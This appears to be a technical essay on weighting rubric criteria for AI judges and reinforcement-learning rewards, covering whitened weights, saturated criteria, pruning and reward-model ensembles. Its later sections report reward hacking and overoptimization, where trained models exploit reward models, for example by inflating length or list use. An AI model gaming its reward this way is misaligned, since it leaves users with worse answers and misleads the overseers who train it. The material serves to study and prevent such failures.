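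It starts from a real problem with equal weights. If a rubric contains three versions of the same requirement, a response that meets the requirement gets credit three times. To correct for this, the researchers use the covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for every criterion. Its diagonal holds each criterion's variance, and the other cells show how far each pair of criteria pass and fail together. Writing Σ for this matrix and **1** for a list of ones, the weights are

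w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**

Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) is called whitening. It converts the verdicts into uncorrelated quantities with equal variance, which the method then weights equally.

The justification is a limit on how often the weighted rubric prefers the worse of two responses:

P(error) ≤ exp(−½ (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here μ lists each criterion's edge, or how strongly its verdicts favour the better response on average. The numerator measures the weighted rubric's total edge, and the denominator measures the variance of its noise. The best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but estimating μ requires labelled pairs of responses. Shen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that, after whitening, no criterion is known to have a larger edge than another. Equal weights are then the safest choice.

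The researchers argue that a developer can estimate Σ from unlabelled responses because the way criteria overlap is "an intrinsic property of the rubric set", not of any particular pair of responses.

### Whether the covariance belongs to the rubric

The claim is easiest to test on uncorrelated criteria, where each weight is one divided by the criterion's standard deviation, or 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Pass rate | Variance | Weight | Weight relative to a 50% pass rate |
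|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 10.1 | 5.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 31.6 | 15.8 |
| 100% | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Suppose a careful judge grades recipe replies, half of which give the oven temperature. If 1% of the replies advise serving chicken pink, the chicken criterion gets five times the weight of the temperature criterion. If half of the replies do, the two weights are equal. The rubric and the judge are the same in both cases, so the covariance must depend partly on the replies. Correlations also depend on the sample. Giving the temperature and explaining how to tell when the dish is done may be correlated in a mixture of careful and careless replies, but uncorrelated among careful ones.

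The change in weights can affect which reply wins. With the weights from the first sample, a safe reply that omits the oven temperature scores 10.1, and a dangerous reply that includes it scores 2.0. With the weights from the second sample, the two replies tie.

The formula gives the dangerous-advice criterion five times the weight of the temperature criterion because failures are rare, not because they are serious. That weight seems sensible for dangerous advice, but a requirement to list the ingredients first gets the same weight if 99% of replies meet it. So does a criterion that no reply violates but that the judge wrongly fails 1% of the time, and there the extra weight only amplifies the judge's errors.

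Variance filters and whitening treat low-variance criteria in opposite ways. *FinResearchBench II* gives no weight to a criterion that is constant across responses, while whitening gives a criterion more weight as its variance approaches zero. Both rules use variance, but their weights differ most for criteria that almost every response passes.

The assumption of equal edges after whitening explains much of the disagreement. Suppose each criterion favours the better reply in 80% of the pairs it separates, and count ties as zero. A criterion with a 50% pass rate separates half of all pairs, and one with a 99% pass rate separates 2%. If the criteria's noise is uncorrelated, the weights that minimise the researchers' error limit are 0.73 and 0.60 respectively, so the rarer failure deserves slightly less weight rather than five times as much. A fivefold weight would be right if the 99% criterion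 always favoured the better reply and the 50% criterion did so only 60% of the time. That might be true of pink chicken, but a developer would need labelled pairs to check.

In the error limit, Σ describes only noise, the part of the verdicts that the true preference doesn't explain. An estimate of Σ from unlabelled verdicts also includes real differences in quality. A criterion that separates good replies from bad ones has a large between-response spread because of those differences, and whitening lowers its weight as if the spread were noise. The oven-temperature criterion's verdicts never change on a repeat, while the warm-tone criterion's verdicts flip from run to run. Because both have pass rates of about 50%, they get the same weight if neither correlates with other criteria.

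Whitening reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it. If two criteria with equal variance are near duplicates, each gets about 71% of the weight of a similar criterion that stands alone. Together they count about 1.41 times as much as that criterion, compared with twice as much under equal weights.

### Gains in accuracy

Despite these objections, the weights improved results in the researchers' tests on two sets of response pairs with known preferences: 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers reasoning, mathematics and coding, and about 10,200 from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which records the choices of human users. The table shows how often each approach picked the right response.

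| | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | PPE, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Decomposed rubric, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Decomposed rubric, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Decomposed rubric, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the complete method adds 17.7 percentage points, 14.4 from the rubric and 3.3 from the weights. On 350 pairs, 3.3 points is about 12 pairs, and the method's lead over weights chosen by a model is about three pairs. The PPE results are more convincing because they rest on many more pairs, and whitened weights score highest there with both judges.

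Whitened weights also helped when Shen and colleagues used rubrics as training rewards. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, before training, 81.3% after training with equal weights, and 82.8% after training with whitened weights.

The choice of sample responses mattered more than the choice of weights. The method generates its criteria from eight sample responses, normally four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using only GPT-4o's responses lowered accuracy on JudgeBench with whitened weights from 73.3% to 62.3%, and using a mixture of GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 60.3%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the covariance, because changing the samples also changes the criteria. Whitened weights beat equal weights in every case, by 3.3 to 6.0 points.

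None of these tests measured how well the rubrics detect rare violations. Correcting for overlap could improve choices between two ordinary responses on average, even if nearly constant criteria were poorly weighted.

### Splitting criteria that many responses meet

One step in the method keeps most criteria from reaching a 99% pass rate. If more than two of the eight sample responses meet a criterion, a language model proposes two narrower ones. Separate checks discard new criteria that largely repeat or contradict existing ones, or that score a weak model's responses above a strong model's. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

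The threshold is so strict that the method splits even a criterion that four of the eight responses meet, which has the largest possible variance. The process therefore favours merits that few responses have, even when this lowers variance. This moves the weighting problem from criteria that almost every response meets to criteria that almost none meet, because a merit that one response in a hundred shows gets the same extra weight as a requirement that one in a hundred fails.

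Splitting is useful for many requirements. "Gives cooking instructions" might become "gives the oven temperature" and "explains how to tell when the dish is done", which reveal more about a reply's quality. Prohibitions are harder to split. Strong models seldom recommend pink chicken, so all eight samples will usually pass the criterion that prohibits it. A model asked for a more discriminating criterion might propose "gives the safe internal temperature" and "explains where to insert the thermometer". Both are good requirements, but a reply could meet them and still say that pink chicken is fine.

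The researchers' published examples show this happening. In five of them, on subjects from legal evidence to monkeys, the first rubrics contain a total of six criteria starting with "Avoids", and none of the six appears in the final rubrics. For a prompt about how to learn a lucrative skill in six months, the first rubric penalises unrealistic claims about earnings, but none of the 31 final criteria does. For a prompt for the shortest possible sales email, the first rubric sets a limit of 100 words and discourages technical detail, but one of the 30 final criteria rewards naming technologies such as caching. A sixth example, a simple puzzle about apples, keeps all its original criteria. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often prohibitions disappear.

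Shen and colleagues instruct the model not to lose critical information when it splits a criterion. They also warn that too much splitting can produce criteria that track quirks of the sample responses, and they rely on the overlap check and the stopping rule to limit the splitting. Neither safeguard tests whether the new criteria still forbid what the old one did. The sample of eight responses is unlikely to reveal the loss either, because if 1% of responses violate a prohibition, there is a 92% chance that none of the eight does.

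### Variance close to zero

If a criterion has no variance, Σ can't be inverted and the formula gives no weights. The proof that the weights are stable excludes this case by assuming that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is above zero. For uncorrelated criteria, the eigenvalues are the variances.

A smallest eigenvalue slightly above zero isn't much better. The proof bounds the error in Σ^(−1/2) by the error in Σ times a factor that grows as the smallest eigenvalue falls, in proportion to its −3/2 power. If the smallest variance belongs to a criterion with a 99% pass rate, the bound is about 127 times as loose as when every pass rate is 50%, so the largest weights are also the least certain.

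Small samples cause a related problem. Eight responses graded on 20 criteria produce a covariance matrix with at least 12 zero eigenvalues, even if every criterion varies. The criteria are specific to one prompt, so a developer can't add responses to other prompts. A usable estimate needs many more responses to the same prompt or a correction to the matrix. Shen and colleagues don't describe a minimum variance or shrinkage, a common correction that pulls extreme estimates towards a more moderate value.

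A developer could remove constant criteria before whitening, but a single reply could then change a criterion's weight abruptly. The chicken criterion has a weight of 14.2 if one reply in 200 fails it, about seven times that of the temperature criterion, and a weight of zero if none does. A minimum variance of 0.01 would remove this jump by capping the weight at 10, but the developer would then be choosing the criterion's importance rather than learning it from the data.

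### Weights from importance or stability

Two later methods get their weights from other sources. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge which of two criteria matters more for the user's request. The model is given each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two answers agree. The method then calculates the weights that best fit the comparisons. In the paper's example, two responses answer a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats the correct answer, because two minor criteria outweigh the essential one.

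These weights depend only on the request and the rubric, so they are properties of the rubric set. "Never advises serving chicken pink" would keep its weight whether 1% or half of the replies violated it. The method requires many comparisons, with 380 calls per round for 20 criteria, but one set of weights serves every response to the same request. Yang and colleagues compared their method with the whitened weights and other methods on six sets of response pairs, and report that theirs was consistently more accurate. However, importance weights don't measure whether the judge can apply a criterion.

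Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) weight individual verdicts in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*. Their judge applies each criterion to a response under six wordings of the instructions, and the majority decides the verdict. The method then compares the level of disagreement with about 2,000 gold verdicts, and gives less weight to a verdict that changes with the wording. Because the ​weight depends on variation within one response rather than differences between responses, a criterion doesn't gain or lose weight just because most responses pass it. The researchers report better accuracy on five sets of response pairs.

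The gold verdicts don't prevent a consistently wrong judge from getting full weight. A verdict's weight is the share of calibration cases whose distance from the gold verdict is at least as large as the disagreement among the six wordings. If all six agree, that disagreement is zero, so every calibration case qualifies and the weight before normalisation is 1, whatever the gold verdicts are. The method's guarantee limits only how often a correct verdict gets a low weight, so it allows any number of wrong verdicts to get high weights. A broken judge that passes every recipe under all six wordings would receive full weight on every verdict, including those on the replies that recommend pink chicken.

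## Criteria that stop varying during training

Filtering a fixed pool of criteria once may not be enough, because reinforcement learning changes the model's responses at every step. Half the responses may fail a criterion at the start of training, and all of them may pass it later. Researchers call a criterion saturated when every response the model now produces satisfies it. Training samples only a few responses at a time, so in practice most methods treat a criterion as saturated when all the latest ones pass.

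### From rewards to advantages

Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each response with the rest of its group, which often has eight members. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's own and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the response's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here r is the response's reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

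Suppose eight recipe replies differ on only one criterion, and one of them fails it by recommending undercooked chicken. If a pass earns 1 and a fail 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The failing reply has an advantage of (0 − 0.875) / 0.331, or −2.65, and each of the others has +0.38. If no reply fails, every reward equals the mean and all eight advantages are zero.

| Replies that fail, out of eight | Advantage of a failing reply | Advantage of a passing reply |
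|---|---|---|
| 0 | none fail | 0 |
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none pass |

These numbers don't depend on the criterion's weight. Doubling the weight doubles both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same. If replies differ on only one criterion, a trivial requirement therefore changes the model as much as an essential one. Weights matter only when several criteria vary in the same group.

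A criterion that all eight replies satisfy adds the same amount to every reward. Subtracting the mean removes that amount, so deleting the criterion does not change the group's advantages. However, deleting it also removes the penalty for any later reply that fails the requirement, which could otherwise receive an advantage of −2.65.

### Eight clean replies

If 2% of replies recommend pink chicken, 85% of groups of eight contain no such reply (0.98⁸). Even at a failure rate of 10%, 43% of groups contain no failures. At 95% confidence, eight passes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 31%. Ruling out rates above 2% takes 149 passes in a row, or 19 groups.

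Those 19 groups are hard to collect for a criterion specific to one prompt, because a training run may use each prompt only two or three times. Evidence accumulates much faster for a criterion that applies to every prompt. A batch of 64 prompts with eight replies each contains 512 replies, about ten of which would be dangerous at a rate of 2%. *MetaRubric* (2026), a method that adjusts a rubric's weights during training, pools criteria with the same role and severity, because errors on any single criterion are too sparse to guide its weight.

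### Ties at high scores

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted how often all the responses in a group received the same score while they trained a model with their method, RACE. The model, Qwen3-8B, alternates between answering prompts and learning to write better rubrics for them, and a much smaller frozen model acts as judge. Of 32,653 groups of eight responses, 24.5% were tied, with a standard deviation of exactly zero. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 95.5% of the tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. The researchers conclude that ties almost always occur because every response satisfies all the criteria.

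The data support the weaker claim that high scores were normal in this run and more frequent in tied groups. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of all groups, which implies the same was true of about 69% of the groups that did not tie. The judge gave each response a single overall score, so we can't tell from the scores which criteria a response met. The same pattern would appear if the judge gave most competent-looking responses the same high mark, as Lin's judges may have done with examination essays.

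Ties also did not become more common as the model improved. The rate was 24.2% around step 50 and 22.4% around step 700, although the average spread within groups fell from 0.073 to 0.064. RACE's rubrics were improving too, which may have offset the effect of the model's improvement. In a check on 100 prompts, the tie rate under a rival method that switches between the two roles on a fixed schedule stayed between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000.

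Counts of individual criteria look different from counts of tied groups. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) reports that research on POW3R, a weighting method, found 17–26% of criteria were saturated, meaning that every response satisfied them, and 20–33% were "dead", meaning that no response did. Universal failure was, if anything, more common than universal success.

To diagnose a tie within a group, RACE measures how similar the responses are in wording and meaning. If they are similar in both, it attributes the tie to the responses and skips the group. If they differ, it attributes the tie to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as practice material for the rubric writer. But a tie on the chicken criterion is correct if all eight recipes are safe, even if they differ in every sentence.

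The practice generally made the rubrics better at identifying good responses. On RewardBench 2, a test with known correct choices, they averaged 49.2, against 46.0 for the fixed-schedule method, and scored higher in five of six categories. They scored lower on safety, at 41.6 against 43.5. That gap is small and could be noise, but safety is also the category where one would expect searching for criteria whose scores vary to help least.

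### Replacing satisfied criteria

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and replaced individual criteria as the model came to satisfy them. The model wrote eight scripts per request, and they used each request twice. A criterion becomes eligible for replacement when all eight scripts get full marks on it. A criterion stays if all the scripts do badly on it, since it may describe something the model still has to learn. GPT-5.4 compares the eight scripts and writes up to three new criteria about differences that the rubric misses. The judge then rescores the same scripts before the model learns from them.

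The researchers also tracked when each of the original criteria first reached full marks. The cumulative share that had done so rose throughout training, and more steeply later. A cumulative share can only rise, but if the chance of reaching full marks had stayed constant, the rise would have slowed in the second half as fewer criteria remained. The steeper rise therefore suggests that the model really was satisfying more of them.

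Replacing the criterion restored some variance in 78.2% of 3,336 cases. In one of them, all eight scripts had full marks for including the elements the user asked for. The new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues, and one script got full marks, another got zero and several scored in between. On twelve fixed measures of quality, the model trained on the changing rubric averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for the same model trained on an unchanging rubric. Human raters preferred its scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and the other model's in 13.

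Criteria that penalise a flaw restored variance more often than criteria that reward a merit (78.2% against 67.5%) and were less likely to saturate again. Prohibitions can evidently be very informative when they target faults the model currently commits. This procedure would produce a prohibition about pink chicken only if a reply in the current group recommended it.

### Spread and validity

A method that rewards spread in scores will produce it even if the new criteria make no sense, so *EvoRubric* tests validity separately. One model writes both the responses and new criteria, and earns a reward for criteria that separate the current responses. A frozen copy of the original model first screens out criteria that are false, unsupported or redundant. The reward for spread shrinks as the share of rejected criteria grows.

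Three annotators checked the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts after each of four passes through the training data. The share of invalid criteria rose from 1.1% to 5.1% with the screening, and from 12.1% to 39.1% without it. At the end of the unscreened run, 30 of the 192 stored criteria contradicted medical facts. They had all entered the store through sets that separated the responses and agreed with other generated sets, so neither property protected much against error.

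Both tests improved the final model. On HealthBench, which grades medical answers with rubrics written by experts, the full method scored 45.1. Without the reward for spread, it scored 38.9, the same as ordinary training on a fixed rubric. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, removing the validity check lowered the score the most, from 53.8 to 47.8, which is below the 49.3 the model scored before any training.

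*EvoRubric* removes a newly discovered criterion from its store as soon as all eight responses in a group show the desired behaviour, but it never changes the original rubric. For a question about storing insulin, the original rubric takes off ten points for saying that insulin can be frozen. That penalty applies for the whole run, however rarely a response incurs it. If the model had discovered an equally important prohibition during training, it could be removed after a single group in which no response violated it.

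### Weights that follow the current group

Other methods keep every criterion but change its weight during training. Yazdani and colleagues instead re-estimate each criterion's difficulty, and they give the formulas of two such weighting methods for comparison. DIVA, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2026, weights each criterion by its variance in the current group plus a small constant, with no term for importance.

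Suppose four of eight recipe replies give the oven temperature, and one of those four also recommends pink chicken. The temperature criterion has a variance of 0.25 and the chicken criterion 0.109. If the constant is negligible, the rewards are:

| Replies | DIVA reward | DIVA advantage | Advantage with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 safe, with temperature | 1.00 | +1.19 | +1.29 |
| 1 dangerous, with temperature | 0.70 | +0.25 | −0.77 |
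| 4 safe, without temperature | 0.30 | −0.96 | −0.77 |

Under DIVA's weights, training makes the dangerous reply more likely. A larger constant would bring the weights closer together and reduce this effect.

POW3R, from Tyagi and colleagues (2026), is a more cautious method that multiplies each criterion's importance weight by a factor based on the criterion's standard deviation. It averages this factor over time, blends it with 1 and keeps it between fixed limits, so a criterion whose scores have varied little for a while loses weight but always stays in the reward. But POW3R updates the factor only after scoring a group, so it applies the reduced weight to the first dangerous reply after a long period of little variation.

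*CompoWorld* (2026), which describes a way of training agents, weights criteria by failure rate instead of variance. Each criterion's weight is proportional to its failure rate plus a constant, and the constant keeps satisfied criteria in the reward. Requirements that every response fails therefore get the most weight, although they provide no signal until at least one response succeeds.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) computes a separate advantage for each criterion, which has nearly the opposite effect to DIVA. In the example, the dangerous reply gets an advantage of −2.65 on the chicken criterion and +1 on the temperature criterion. The gap between passing and failing is 1.5 times as large for chicken as for temperature, compared with 0.44 times under DIVA. Like the inverse-covariance weights, this method gives rare failures extra influence whether or not they are serious.

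The same method uses a criterion only if its reliability, fixed before training, is at least 0.8 and its standard deviation in the current group exceeds 5% of its score range. For a yes-or-no criterion and eight responses, one failure gives a standard deviation of 0.33, so the second condition excludes only unanimous groups. A criterion that every response had been passing therefore comes back into use as soon as one response fails it, as long as the judge is still grading it.

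### Contradictory criteria with high spread

Pruning by standard deviation is harsher because it deletes criteria. DR Tulu, a 2025 system for writing research reports, keeps a permanent set of criteria for each prompt and adds new ones as the model's responses change. After each group of eight responses, it drops any added criterion with zero standard deviation and keeps the five remaining added criteria with the highest.

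*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to questions about people's feelings and intentions, and reports a case in which it went wrong. The task was to say whether a remark about the speed of photons was a joke. It wasn't, but the permanent criteria were based on the assumption that it was. The model then added two criteria that rewarded arguing for the correct answer. The next time it saw the same clip, it added both again, word for word, as faults to penalise.

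The model had written mirror-image criteria despite an explicit instruction not to, and each copy cancelled its original. Three responses that met both of the correct criteria should have had advantages of +1.11 but got zero. Two responses that partly met the mistaken permanent criteria got +1.08 each. The pruning rule would still keep all four contradictory criteria, because their standard deviations were the highest in the rubric, at 0.50 for one pair and 0.48 for the other.

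Ong and colleagues don't say how often such contradictions arise, and they were arguing for their own method. But their broader measurements are consistent with this. On one of their tasks, judging a speaker's sentiment, only about 30–36% of the variation in rubric rewards was between correct and incorrect answers. The rest was among responses that were equally right or equally wrong. Across four tasks, models trained with evolving, pruned rubrics scored within a point of models trained with fixed ones. When Tian and colleagues tried an adapted version of the method on their video scripts, it scored 70.4, slightly below the 72.0 for a fixed rubric.

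### The cost of keeping a satisfied criterion

A criterion that every response in the current group satisfies cancels out, so it contributes no signal. That is the usual argument for dropping it, but dropping it doesn't strengthen the signal from the other criteria either. The gains in *RARE* came from the new criteria. Tian and colleagues didn't test adding those criteria while keeping the old ones, so their results can't show that removing the old ones helped.

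A better argument for dropping criteria is that it can reduce the compute needed for judging, though how much depends on how the judge works. If the judge makes a separate call for each criterion, dropping half the criteria halves the number of calls. If it grades the whole rubric in one call, as in *RARE*, dropping criteria only shortens the prompt. Tian and colleagues' replacement procedure needed 7.8% more calls than a fixed rubric.

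The strongest argument against keeping a rarely violated criterion in the reward is that the judge will sometimes flag good replies. Suppose it wrongly fails one good reply in 200 on each criterion, and that its errors are independent. With 20 satisfied criteria and eight replies per group, 55% of groups will contain at least one false flag. If there is only one and the replies otherwise tie, the wrongly failed reply gets the full −2.65. When 2% of replies are dangerous and the judge catches 95% of them, about 79% of its flags on the chicken criterion are correct. When 0.1% are dangerous, only 16% are correct, and the model learns nothing useful from most of the penalties. Such a criterion is therefore worth keeping only if the judge raises very few false flags on it or the harm is serious enough to justify the noise.

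However, removing a criterion risks letting the old behaviour return. Nothing in the reward then discourages the failure, and another criterion may encourage it. For example, rewarding specific cooking times could produce more dangerous ones. Many training runs penalise drift from the starting model, but this protects only what the model could already do at the start and works against anything it has learned since. *RARE* used a very small penalty of this kind, and *EvoRubric* used none.

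### Retired criteria on fresh responses

*RARE* comes closest to testing this risk directly. Tian and colleagues took 940 cases in which they had replaced criteria during the first pass through the data. They had the model write eight new scripts per request at the end of that pass and eight more at the end of training, and graded them on the retired criteria.

| | When replaced | End of first pass | End of training |
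|---|---|---|---|
| All eight scripts get full marks | 100% | 56.0% | 66.3% |
| Individual scripts with full marks | 100% | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| Average score | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The paper describes the earlier requirements as largely satisfied, which is fair for the average script. But in 44% of cases, criteria that had looked saturated were no longer saturated in the next sample. If every script had had the same 86.6% chance of full marks, all eight would have succeeded only 32% of the time, rather than the observed 56%. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain requests, for which the original eight perfect scripts were poor predictors of the model's next ones.

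Some of the drop is probably luck. The procedure selected criteria when all eight scripts happened to pass, so a new sample would look worse even if the model hadn't changed. The model may also have got worse on these criteria after they were removed. The recovery by the end of training counts against a steady decline, but a model still graded on the old criteria might have improved more. Tian and colleagues did not grade the fixed-rubric model's scripts in the same way, so neither explanation can be ruled out. The criteria also concerned script quality, where a failure in one script in ten is tolerable, but that rate would not be acceptable for dangerous advice.

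A cleaner test would start two runs from the same checkpoint, delete the satisfied criteria in only one, and grade both on the deleted criteria afterwards. Tian and colleagues used nearly this design for another purpose. They continued training from shared checkpoints with either an old or a revised rubric, and after 20 steps, runs using the revised rubric scored 0.79 points higher in overall quality. They did not report results on the requirements that the revision changed.

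A developer can also stop rewarding a criterion but keep checking it. At the end of each training stage, *MetaRubric* grades a subset of responses on every criterion, separately from the training reward. Such a check would reveal a returning failure without adding false flags to the reward, if the subset is large enough to include rare failures.

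## Reward models that agree outside their training data

Training changes a model's responses, so the scorer used in training eventually grades text unlike anything its developers tested it on. Researchers have studied this problem longest in reward models, which are language models trained to predict which responses people prefer. A common safeguard is to train several reward models and distrust a score when they disagree. But low disagreement can be falsely reassuring, much like low variance in a criterion.

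### Scores for unfamiliar responses

A reward model gives each response a single number, without using written criteria. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with the one a person preferred. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. A two-point lead therefore means an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response.

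A developer can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, or generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). Both methods select for high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it. As optimisation continues, the responses become less like those in the training pairs (distribution shift). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of this kind of training, points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over existing comparisons and still make large errors on the kinds of responses that optimisation leads to.

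Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage in an artificial setting. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on these labels, optimised responses against a proxy, and tracked the scores from both models. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's "gold" score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the curve

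R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the starting model's usual output, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the improvement disappears. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

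Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, selecting for the highest proxy scores would raise the gold score half as much as the proxy score, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different form or the proxies were failing in some other way.

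### Penalising disagreement

If five reward models give a response very different scores, some of them must be wrong. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used such disagreement as a warning during optimisation. They trained five models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

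In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a typical single model. With a quarter of the training pairs deliberately mislabelled, the gain was up to about 75%. With these noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the plain mean but not under the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance.

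Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five scores during reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the reward was the plain mean but only by about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. The penalty evidently kept the model away from responses on which the five reward models disagreed, but it doesn't apply to a response that all five overrate equally. Because the low variance at the end of such a run is partly a product of the penalty, it is weak evidence that the remaining scores are right.

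### Five models with a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra for this problem. Suppose each of five models scores a response at its true quality q plus an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9. Each error then behaves like the sum of a part c that all five models share, with variance 0.9, and a private part u, with variance 0.1:

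score = q + c + u

The differences between the five scores depend only on the private parts, because q and c are the same for all five models and cancel. The variance of the five scores, calculated with the usual divisor of 4, is therefore 0.1 on average. A developer who assumes that the errors are independent will divide this by 5 and conclude that the mean score has an error variance of 0.02. But averaging shrinks only the private parts, so the true error variance is

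0.9 + 0.1/5 = 0.92

or 46 times the estimate. For J models with error variance σ² and correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ), and the error variance of the mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). The table applies these formulas to five models with error variance 1.

| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean, assuming independence | True error variance of the mean |
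|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

As the correlation rises, the estimated error falls while the true error grows. Adding models makes the mismatch worse. With 100 models and a correlation of 0.9, the estimated error is 0.001, but the true error is 0.901.

No other statistic computed from the scores can recover the error that the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. If five reward models all give long recipes two extra points, long recipes may deserve them, or all five models may overrate length, and only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

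An outside measure, such as a stronger model, also makes errors. If its errors are unrelated to the ensemble's, they look like an error that all the ensemble's members share, so the ensemble appears worse than it is. If the stronger model makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, the comparison doesn't reveal them. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two outside measures with unrelated errors, but these are hard to find. Two models from different families that they tried as outside measures had a rank correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

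### Similar test scores, different choices

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for shared errors in reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained five versions of a model at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each version five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models looked interchangeable on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

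The models differed much more when choosing among new responses. Two of the largest models chose the same summary as the best of 16 57% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run, and 40% of the time if they did not. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning. Disagreement therefore carries some information about distribution shift, but less when the models share a pretraining run.

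The ensembles reflected this difference. The researchers used each kind of scorer to pick the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting model's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single scorer, 87.3% with the mean of five scorers from one pretraining run, and 90.0% with the mean of five from separate runs. Subtracting the standard deviation to penalize disagreement gave 89.5% with separate runs, so the benefit at this size came from averaging rather than from the penalty. At the smallest size, the penalty helped slightly.

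Even in the more diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. When a model was trained for helpfulness with such an ensemble, about half of its replies contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Three of the five members produced the same result when used alone. Training for better summaries doubled their length and the amount of text they copied from the source. Training for factual consistency produced short summaries with few numbers, which reduced the chance of getting a number wrong.

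Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between the better and worse responses in their training data, but underestimate it far from that data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later proved a related result, that an ensemble whose members share a bias steers training towards whatever the biased average scores highly.

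The larger reward model used as an evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. A general language model that had not seen that data detected more cases in which further training made the responses worse.

### Accuracy and confidence in recent reward models

These early experiments used models that are small by current standards, but newer reward models have similar weaknesses. *reWordBench* (2025) edits the responses in a standard benchmark in ways that shouldn't change which one is better. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy, and some did significantly worse than random guessing.

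Retraining a reward model on known failures doesn't necessarily help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model that its developers retrained on the exploits a language model had discovered. Retraining barely changed its test accuracy, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and did not prevent further exploitation. A test accuracy of about 78% therefore didn't rule out serious errors in either version.

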